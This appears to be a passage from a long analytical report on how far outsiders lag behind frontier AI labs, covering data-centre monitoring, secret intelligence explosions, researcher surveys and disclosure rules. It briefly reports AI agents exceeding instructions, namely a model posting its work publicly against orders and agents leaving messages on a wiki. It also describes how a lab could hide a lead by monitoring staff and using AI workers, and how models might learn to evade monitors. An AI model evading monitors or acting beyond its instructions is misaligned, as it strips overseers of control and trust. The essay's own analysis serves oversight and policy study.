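If two independent searches each found 10 sites, with 5 in common, the estimated total would be about 20. But Wiedermann-Möller started from the data of the researchers whose work Reuters had reported, so their searches were not independent. They would tend to find the same sites, which makes the overlap, $c$, too large and the estimate too low. Neither group could find agents that left no public trace.

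### When insiders are surprised

People inside a lab don't always know what is coming either. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a modest research preview. Its model was a refined version of one that had finished training early that year, and developers had been using similar models for months. Staff reportedly bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

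OpenAI's staff knew what the model could do but not how much the public would want a simple way to talk to it, and they could learn that only by releasing it. Some board members knew even less. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. An outsider who concluded from the quiet launch that OpenAI had nothing important to show would have been right about the company's expectations but wrong about the result.

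DeepSeek-V3 surprised people at rival labs. DeepSeek published the model on 26 December 2024 and put the computing cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, far less than many people thought such a model required. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025, an anonymous poster who claimed to work on AI at Meta wrote that people there were panicking because V3 had beaten Llama 4, Meta's unreleased next model, on benchmarks. Nobody confirmed the poster's identity, but journalists soon reported that teams at Meta were studying how DeepSeek had done it.

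Not every insider was surprised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the long-running fall in training costs. He had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but public evidence supported his view. DeepSeek had described much of V3's design in a May 2024 paper on its previous model, so an outsider who had read that paper closely could have been better prepared than an employee of a rival lab who had not. Lab employees' accounts of their own lab's models therefore deserve much more weight than their opinions of how far behind their competitors are.

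## Whether a large lead could be kept secret

Most of the delays that outsiders could measure in 2026 lasted weeks or a few months, but some people worry that one lab could pull far ahead of its rivals without anyone outside knowing. The worry usually involves an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. During such a process, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

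*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the usual reasons for thinking an intelligence explosion could not stay secret. A frontier project employs many people, any of whom might talk. Its data centres are visible from space. It constantly needs new capital, which is easier to raise in public. It may also need customers, if training turns out to require their conversations with the model. Foreign intelligence services, especially China's, would also be looking. The post calls these objections reasonable but not decisive, and concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

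### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Data centres are the hardest of these things to hide. A modern AI data centre gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, where researchers can count the fans in a satellite image. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish the building from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers found an Amazon site in Mississippi. They read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, searched images of the area for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

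Epoch uses the type of cooling and the size and number of the fans to estimate how much heat a site's cooling equipment can remove. From this it estimates the site's IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw. Local permits provide a check. For a Google site in Omaha, the fans implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

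The next step is from power to chips. If $P$ is the IT power, $s$ the power of a server divided by the number of AI chips in it, and $k$ an allowance for other computing equipment, the number of chips is

$$n = \frac{P}{s \times k}$$

Epoch sets $k$ at 1.14. A figure for $s$ is available for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 MW. That is 1.91 kilowatts per chip. From August to early November 2026, Epoch put the whole site at about 946 MW, so

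$$n = \frac{946{,}000}{1.91 \times 1.14} \approx 434{,}000$$

The filing lists about 440,000 chips in three phases. The agreement is a weak test, because the 946 MW appears to be derived from the filing itself, by multiplying the servers' 830 MW by 1.14. A fairer test starts from the cooling equipment, which Epoch thought could support about 850 MW. That implies 390,000 chips, 11% fewer than in the filing. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range would be about 280,000 to 550,000 chips.

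The chips in turn limit the available computation. Epoch puts the site's theoretical peak at $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second. If a lab used every chip for 90 days and achieved 40% of the peak, an assumed figure, it could perform

$$2.2 \times 10^{21} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 6.8 \times 10^{27}$$

operations. By the $6ND$ formula, this is nearly 12,000 times the computation that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. A secret model that needed ten times as much would have to come from several such sites or a much longer run.

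Construction also gives outsiders advance notice. Workers had begun clearing land for Colossus 2 by 28 February 2025, 233 days before the date when Epoch AI thinks the first cluster was running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that in 2026 the site would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s, older Nvidia chips that serve as a common unit. By the end of November, Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site ten times larger than the record holder would be almost two years ahead of that trend and hard to miss.

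### What the chips cannot show

A satellite image of a data center does not show whose models are running there. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. Agreements to rent computing power are often secret, so outsiders may not know how much of a site each company uses.

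Outsiders can't tell what a data center's chips are doing. They could be training one large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists each site's capacity and notes that sites don't always run at full capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of the maximum.

Even the amount of computation is uncertain if the type of chip is unknown. On 6 November 2026, according to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45% after changing its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

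In early December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a lot of capacity. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Some outsiders may have better information than the public, because the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a private model that also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

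The most serious limitation of satellite monitoring is that it can't detect a better method, which needs no new building. DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with perhaps a hundredth of the training computation, and satellite images could not have shown why. The forum post adds that a lab would finish most of its construction before an intelligence explosion began, and that a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers.

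In principle, an outsider could estimate how many chips a lab needs to serve its customers and ask what the rest are used for. But this requires knowing how heavily people use each model and how much computation each answer takes. A lab could also make this estimate less accurate by serving customers with small models distilled from its best one, which would free most of its chips for research.

### How few people would have to know

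Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects the first AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task to remain a closely guarded secret for some months. Only a few teams in an isolated part of the company, together with its leaders and security staff, would know what the latest models could do. He contrasts this with two Google projects, Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the American military. Those projects needed more people and reached the press in 2018.

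A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a probability $q$ of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ people keep it for $t$ months is

$$(1-q)^{nt}$$

If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret each month, 2,000 people have almost no chance of keeping it for six months (about six in a million), while 40 people have a 79% chance. These numbers are invented, and people's decisions to talk are not independent, since one leak can encourage others. But Kokotajlo's argument depends only on a large reduction in the number of people who know, which doesn't require AI systems to do all the research.

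The forum post explains how a lab might achieve that reduction. It could move junior researchers to other projects, which would attract less attention than dismissing them, and let a small group of scientists direct thousands of AI workers. The AI workers cannot meet journalists outside work, and their operators can record everything they write and erase their memories. The lab could also use AI to monitor employees' computers and keep potential whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

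Anthropic worked nothing like this in 2026. METR could date the company's internal models by the day most employees got access, so most employees knew about them. A reviewer of the post doubted that a lab would reorganise itself so drastically, given its staff's wishes and inertia. The author thought the objection reasonable but not very strong if the leadership was determined.

Events since then have weakened the claim that AI workers are discreet. An experimental OpenAI model posted its work on GitHub against its instructions, and OpenAI's agents left messages on a German wiki. A lab that replaced employees with AI agents to prevent leaks would have to make the agents much more reliable or cut them off from the internet completely.

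Kokotajlo recognises one exception to his argument, since a developer could hardly hide a model that had to learn continuously from millions of customers. He expected secrecy to be feasible if the breakthrough came within a few years, but said he would be glad to be wrong.

### Whether a leader still needs customers

A lab has a strong commercial reason to release a model when a rival may offer something similar next month. A lab that is sure of its lead can wait, and it may prefer to use its chips for research. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were true, renting those chips to customers would make sense only at very high prices.

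But the lab still has to pay for the chips. A start-up founder in the same study said that "holding a model back is expensive" and thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue grow.

The forum post's guess is that an intelligence explosion might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, with a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so that $10 billion to $100 billion would buy roughly 0.3 to 2.6 gigawatts. Private investors have financed projects of that size before, and the post gives as examples the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion. A lab could also raise money by continuing to sell its weaker models or by letting a few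 very profitable customers, such as trading firms, use a restricted version of its best one.

Raising money forces a company to disclose some things. SpaceX's IPO filing revealed the number of chips at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft also gave the cost of building the first two clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt, but that SpaceX removed the figure. These disclosures concern money and equipment, so a lab could make them all without describing its best model. It could also brief large private investors in confidence.

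### Spies and governments

Kokotajlo agrees that foreign intelligence services would find out. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening whether or not the American public does, and compares the situation to the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid it from most of Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

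Foreign spying is therefore more likely to end a lab's lead than to make it public, because a government that steals a method has strong reason to use it without disclosing it. Successful spying would also weaken the lab's excuse for keeping the public uninformed, since its main foreign rival would already know.

The lab's government might help it keep the secret. Kokotajlo reasons that a company that hid its progress from the White House would risk being shut down if an employee reported it. In his view, if the company told the president early and asked for help with security, the president would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. One employee of a frontier lab instead told Field and colleagues that "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Both predictions could be right, since the employee may have been imagining a lab that hadn't told the government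 about its progress.

### Whether anyone would believe a leak

The forum post describes a hypothetical AI researcher who announces online that the intelligence explosion has begun. Most people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might ignore this one. The author thinks a report of actual harm would be more persuasive than a claim that AI was massively speeding up research. In the comments, one reader suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model doing research on its own or a large collection of internal correspondence. Another wondered whether labs might spread false leaks to discredit true ones. There is no evidence that any lab has done so, but false leaks do circulate, such as the fake Mythos parameters of autumn 2026.

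A leaked result that anyone can check, such as a computer-verifiable proof, would be harder to dismiss. But no single file proves that a model can speed up AI research. Even with access to private data and staff, METR could give only an uncertain estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. The Axios report of November 2026 left readers unsure how far ahead the unreleased models were.

In the same discussion, the author expects progress to look fairly smooth inside the labs and increasingly jumpy from outside. If progress became four times as fast and a lab kept to its release schedule, each new model would be four times as big an improvement. Even if the lab kept its secrets no longer than it does now, outsiders would miss more in the same time, and might understand what had happened only after it was over.

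### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether organisations would release AI systems that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

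The most common argument for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, raised in twelve interviews. Limited computing power came up in ten, and fear that others would copy or misuse the model in six. The main argument against doing so was financial pressure, also raised in ten interviews. Seven people mentioned government intervention, and three doubted that labs could keep an advantage, citing spying, staff moves and independent discovery.

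The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on AI self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who find the subject important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, although the team deliberately sought out dissenters. Only seven worked at a frontier lab at the time, and four more had done so earlier. Even if a random sample of 20 had given this result, the true share could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%.

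The classification adds some uncertainty because Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the interviews into the three groups, and only one researcher identified the arguments in them. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. The paper's abstract also reports that 17 of 25 people expected advanced models to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" by companies or governments. That figure is higher, but it is for a looser claim, and the paper does not explain how the two counts relate.

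A model can also be internal without being secret. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 but published a long system card about it. The interviews are evidence about release decisions, but they provide little evidence about whether outsiders would know that an unreleased model existed.

### Existence, capability, method and use

The existence of an advanced model is the hardest part to keep secret because too many people and computer systems have to handle the model, as the leak of Mythos after 30 days of internal use showed. A model that only a small isolated team could use would leave fewer traces, but the lab would still need chips that outsiders can roughly count. If the lab stopped releasing better products, people would ask what the chips were for. They would be less likely to ask if it kept making regular, modest releases.

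A lab can hide a model's use more easily if the work never reaches the outside world. Volunteers began finding further traces of AI agents on public websites within hours of the first report about the German wiki. They would find no such traces of a model that only writes training code and runs experiments on the lab's own computers. Outsiders got their first independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because the company gave METR access.

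A lab can hide how capable a model is more easily than it can hide the model's existence, because a rumour can reveal that a model is strong without showing how strong. The lab also chooses which results to publish, so they show only part of what the model can do. A careful lab could probably keep outsiders unsure for several months whether it was slightly or vastly ahead.

The method is the easiest part to keep from the public. More than two years after releasing o1-preview, OpenAI has not published the full method behind it. Keeping a method from rivals is harder, because they can discover it themselves or hire people who know it. But if a lab also hides its results, rivals have no demonstration that the method works to encourage them. The lead could then last longer than the few months that open-weight developers have recently needed to catch up with public models.

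## What a delay of months means for different observers

How much a delay matters depends on what an outsider would have done with the information. In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, tried to estimate the value of inside knowledge to an AI safety researcher like himself. He compared the private information he would get as an employee of a frontier lab with a crystal ball that would show him everything he would know $n$ months later, and asked how large $n$ must be for the two to be equally useful in helping him make AI go well.

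His answer was 2.5 months, which he says is close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked. He is not very sure of it and would like somebody to run a proper survey.

The figure compares how useful a crystal ball and a job at a lab would be to Shlegeris, not how long labs take to disclose their work. A lab may have years-old secrets that are of no use to him, and one recent secret might change all his plans. The crystal ball would show him news from every company, while the job would give him private information from only one. Labs also keep some projects secret from most of their staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that of an outside researcher like him and that of the chief executive.

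### Three kinds of inside knowledge

Shlegeris puts safety practice first. Lab employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, what goes wrong and how the company prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which gives a model its personality and values. The way a lab combines character training with reinforcement learning for difficult tasks could affect whether a model learns to deceive its developers, a question he studies. Employees can also see how their managers react to worrying test results. Outsiders have few other ways to learn these things, since using a finished model reveals little about how the lab trained its character.

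OpenAI's staff knew about the capabilities of GPT-4 and o1 long before the public did, but Shlegeris thought competition had since forced labs to release models soon after testing them. This part of his estimate may already be out of date, because six months later Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release new frontier models at all.

He ranks algorithms last. He thinks none of the publicly known architecture changes since the first GPT matters much for understanding whether AI systems will pursue the right goals. He allows a few exceptions, including the Chinchilla result and reinforcement learning on chains of thought. He also wishes he had known earlier that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned this well before outsiders did.

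One commenter on Shlegeris's post objected that insiders can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading other people's results. Another wrote that people inside a lab work on promising ideas years before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Someone who could see 2.5 months ahead would miss most of those ideas, so this second objection suggests that the 2.5-month estimate is too low.

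Other comments point the other way. Employees who believe their company has the secret to some capability may ignore good outside research on it. One reader also thought character training was already fairly open, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about how they want their models to behave. That weakens Shlegeris's main example, though a description of the desired character is less informative than the training procedure.

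The commenters disagreed about how many important algorithmic secrets labs have. Shlegeris argues that labs can't have many if open-weight models are close behind. One reader replied that these models look closer than they are because their developers concentrate on coding and are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. Another believed that labs had kept many trade secrets and couldn't reconcile this with the small gap, though distillation might explain it.

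### Why most readers are further behind

Shlegeris often talks to lab employees and hears industry gossip. His crystal ball shows what he would know in 2.5 months, including rumours that never reach a newspaper. Someone who usually learns things three months after he does would need to see about 5.5 months ahead to get the same information.

People who rely on academic studies are even further behind. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each had been public for a median of 281 days when the study came out. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover many subjects, so the figures may not be typical of the field.

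The sample is much larger in medicine, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 studies. For each one, the paper measures the time from the release of the newest model family mentioned in the study to the study's publication. The mean delay rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

Researchers also often test a weaker model than the best one available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or more than eight months of progress at 15 points a year. Most of the test dates were estimates, however, and in the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or just under three months. Those papers may come from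 unusually careful researchers, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two medians.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model from the year before. Readers can avoid most of this extra delay by following the labs' announcements, but then they have to rely on the labs' own tests.

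### How a constant delay hides a growing difference

One common measure of capability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Suppose this length doubles every $T$ months and outsiders see each model $L$ months late. The best private model can then handle tasks longer than the best public one can by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

Estimates from 2026 put $T$ at around four months for software tasks. The table also gives the factors for a doubling time of two months.

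| Delay | Hidden factor if length doubles every 4 months | Hidden factor if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 |

If the delay and the doubling time are both four months, private models can always do tasks twice as long as public models can, but the difference in hours keeps growing. If public models can do an 8-hour task, private ones can do a 16-hour task. A year later, after three more doublings, the figures are 64 and 128 hours, so the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64. If the doubling time then falls to two months while the delay stays at four, private models will be able to do tasks four times as long as public ones can.

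A typical study in Iacono's sample was published about nine months after the release of the model it examined, and in mid-2026 Anthropic's internal models were roughly two months ahead of its public ones. Someone who relies on such a study is therefore about 11 months behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the private model can complete tasks about seven times as long as the studied model can. It is not necessarily seven times as useful, because many jobs consist of short tasks that older models already do well.

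The formula assumes steady growth. If the doubling time was four months until two months ago and has been two months since, a delay of four months hides half a doubling from the first period and a full one from the second. The actual factor is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, but an outsider who uses the old rate will calculate 2. OpenAI's pretraining scores improved unusually fast in 2026, and Pachocki expects that automated research could bring an "avalanche" of further advances as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If he is right, calculations based on past growth will give factors that are too low.

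### What each observer can do with old information

| Observer | Old information is often enough to | Current information is needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | study how a training method affects behaviour | choose a problem that labs have not already solved, or say what the best models cannot do |
| Forecasters | estimate the long-run rate of progress | say what exists today, or notice a change of pace |
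| Governments | write laws about procedures and hire experts | protect computer systems, or restrict a particular model |
| Rivals | decide whether an approach is worth trying | set prices and launch dates |

**Safety researchers** can learn a lot from open-weight models that are several months behind the frontier. If reinforcement learning makes one model's written reasoning less honest, it may well do the same to a newer model trained similarly. Iacono suggests that the pattern of a model's errors can persist after its scores have changed, and that findings about how people use or trust AI often last longer. Claims about what AI cannot do are among the first to go out of date, since one new model can refute them. Iacono offers this as a guide for researchers and has not tested how long each kind of claim lasts.

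Researchers outside the labs have a harder time choosing what to study. They may spend a year on a problem that a lab has already solved, or on a safeguard that fails on the lab's newest model. They may also lack access to the most important model to study. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. In May, Shlegeris thought he knew enough to make reasonable decisions, but he warned that if progress were very fast, a two-month delay could make much of his research irrelevant.

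**Forecasters** can usually tolerate a constant delay. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR plotted each model's task length against the day its lab announced it and found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. If every lab had waited three months before announcing its models, every point would be three months late, but the doubling time would still be correct.

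A forecaster who relies on announcement dates could mistake a change in how long labs wait to announce models for a change in the pace of progress. Suppose task length doubles every six months, and a lab finishes two models 36 months apart, so that the second is six doublings ahead. If the lab waits seven months to announce the first model and one month to announce the second, the announcements are 30 months apart and the doubling time appears to be five months. If it waits one month with the first and seven with the second, the announcements are 42 months apart and the doubling time appears to be seven months.

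Labs may also sell models weaker than their best. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models in-house and offer customers cheaper ones distilled from them. A trend fitted to those products would show what customers could buy, but forecasting how fast AI could speed up research inside the labs would require other evidence.

**Governments** take so long to legislate that learning about a model a few months late makes a limited difference. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between. Even if a legislature needed only 12 months, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow eightfold in that time if it doubled every four months. If the legislature's information was already two months old at the start, the growth would be about elevenfold.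 Laws that require labs to test and report on their models therefore stay useful longer than laws that name a model or fix a level of capability.

Officials have much less time in an emergency. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, they need to know before attackers get similar tools. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) puts the lead of undisclosed models at about two months in early 2026. The institute, which supports the Trump administration's policies, does not explain the figure, but the figure agrees with the estimate from Anthropic's index. The institute complains that a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government testing only of models that a company plans to release to others. That testing can begin up to 30 days before trusted partners get access. If a lab's employees have already used such a model for two months when partners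 get access, officials start at least a month after the employees did.

The US export controls of 12 June 2026 illustrate the same difficulty. They applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month and that the controls did not cover it.

**Rivals** may need only a hint that something is possible. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities had encouraged others to develop their own. According to the summary published by Rethink Priorities, a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, took seven months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, while an open model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Both teams could read OpenAI's paper, so OpenAI's disclosures can't explain the difference. Cottier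 found that access to computing power was a major barrier.

An old hint can be valuable, because a method that worked a year ago still works. Labs can also misjudge what their competitors know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

Disclosure can help a lab's competitors as well as officials. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that the share of computing power a lab spends on its internal models would help officials judge how fast it is automating research. Competitors could use the same figure to learn of a new training run long before the model's release, or it could push them to automate faster. Pachocki accepted a similar drawback when he published OpenAI's pretraining scores, writing that they gave competitors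 "a clearer picture of where we stand".

### How to weigh a signal

An outsider should first work out when the event itself happened. A recent publication date can be misleading. Three of the preprints in Iacono's sample appeared on 15 July 2026, but the newest models tested in them were between 455 and 722 days old. A leak about a finished model likewise describes decisions the lab made months earlier. If the internal date is unknown, estimating a range is better than treating the day of the news as the start. Typical delays are a poor guide to that range because they leave out work that is still secret.

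The existence of a model and its capability need separate estimates. Suppose an observer reads that a lab has an unreleased model far ahead of its public ones. The observer might be 95% sure that the model exists but, if it does, give only a 30% chance that it is far ahead. The probability that the whole claim is true is then

$$0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 29\%$$

Evidence that confirms the model's name would raise the first number and leave the second almost unchanged.

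Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they have different origins. Suppose a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. One such report raises the probability to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. If the second writer copied the first, the probability stays at 50%. A billing record and an employee's account are more likely to be independent than two posts on X.

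A lab's silence is weak evidence that it is doing nothing. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute cites it as a developer whose work the US government cannot see. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. During that year, an outsider could easily have believed that DeepMind had no model to rival GPT-3.

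## Rules and proposals that would shorten the delay

California, New York and the European Union have written rules on frontier models that cover internal use to some extent. These rules help officials more than the public, because most of what companies report about internal models stays confidential.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with over $10^{26}$ operations, about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla. Every three months, these companies must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

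The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
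| What they learn about internal models | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | A general safety framework, with a detailed report once a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
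| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, and a report on each model it releases | The company's safety framework, and a report on each model it releases | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where publication is necessary to deal with a systemic risk |

Kwon and Casper described the laws as they stood in January 2026, and lawmakers may since have changed details of New York's act.

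A quarterly summary can come out after a model has already leaked. Claude Mythos Preview leaked on 26 March 2026, 30 days after Anthropic's staff got it. If the company's summaries follow calendar quarters, the first one that could have covered the model was for the quarter ending on 31 March, five days after the leak. When a model enters use at a random point in a quarter, the quarter ends about 45 days later on average, and the company then has to write the summary.

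SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously within the company and must update them monthly on any investigation. An engineer in another role who notices an unreported model may not be protected. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

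### Where internal models escape the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: they don't make clear which internal uses count, they assume that models change in distinct steps, and they rely on companies to tell officials which models exist.

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a model is due only when people outside the company can use the model. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

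The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which plausibly includes a lab's own research tools. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not apply to a lab that uses AI to develop commercial models. Under the Act's preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, labs would arguably have to submit detailed reports on many internal models too. These boundaries are still untested, and Kwon and Casper expect the EU to receive mainly the general framework for models that stay inside a company.

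Internal models can change every day because no customers depend on a stable version. Staff may train a model further on the lab's own code, connect it to new tools or let it direct other models. Under all three sets of rules, the lab largely decides which changes are big enough to report. A lab might set its threshold at 2 points on a capability index and then make ten updates of half a point each. It could gain 5 points without reporting anything if it compared each version with the one before, but it would reach the threshold at the fourth update if it compared each version with the last one it reported.

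Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of missing information with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register with the state. Officials already know who the best-known labs are, but they don't know which models those labs are running, and registration does not provide that information.

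Even a company that reports on time may tell officials little. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither sets up an independent check. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and he takes this as proof that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real". That may be too harsh, since a lawyer would advise any company not to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. But an official who reads only the compliance framework could miss commitments that matter inside the company.

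A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would impose duties like California's nationwide, including reports on the risks of internal use. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had analysed the full bill, Mowshowitz worries that it would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a single Commerce Department official, so states could not step in if that official did nothing. The Axios report on unreleased models added to the pressure for federal action. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

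### What labs could disclose

The laws largely let companies decide what a report on internal use contains. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for labs to answer. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the lab's core computer systems. This applies even if customers can use the same model, so a lab couldn't avoid the questions by releasing it.

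| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computation they use | Rivals learn of a new model or a change in strategy |
| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human guidance; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals learn how the lab works |
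| Safeguards | How the lab monitors its models, and whether it has tried to get them to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses are forbidden; what the lab does about worrying behaviour | Weak procedures damage the lab's reputation |

The public would get a general account, and sensitive details would go to regulators or auditors bound by confidentiality. A lab might tell regulators at once that a new model belongs to a certain family and tell the public a little later. Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as a significant change, a report would have been due when staff got the model.

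One proposal is for labs to publish a separate periodic report on internal use, rather than add a chapter to each system card, because internal use continues between releases. Labs that find the full list of questions too burdensome could answer a shorter set of four. Three concern safeguards, responses to worrying behaviour and human review of the training process. The fourth is how far, in broad terms, the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. The answer to that question would tell outsiders the most about the difference, and a lab could give it in a paragraph.

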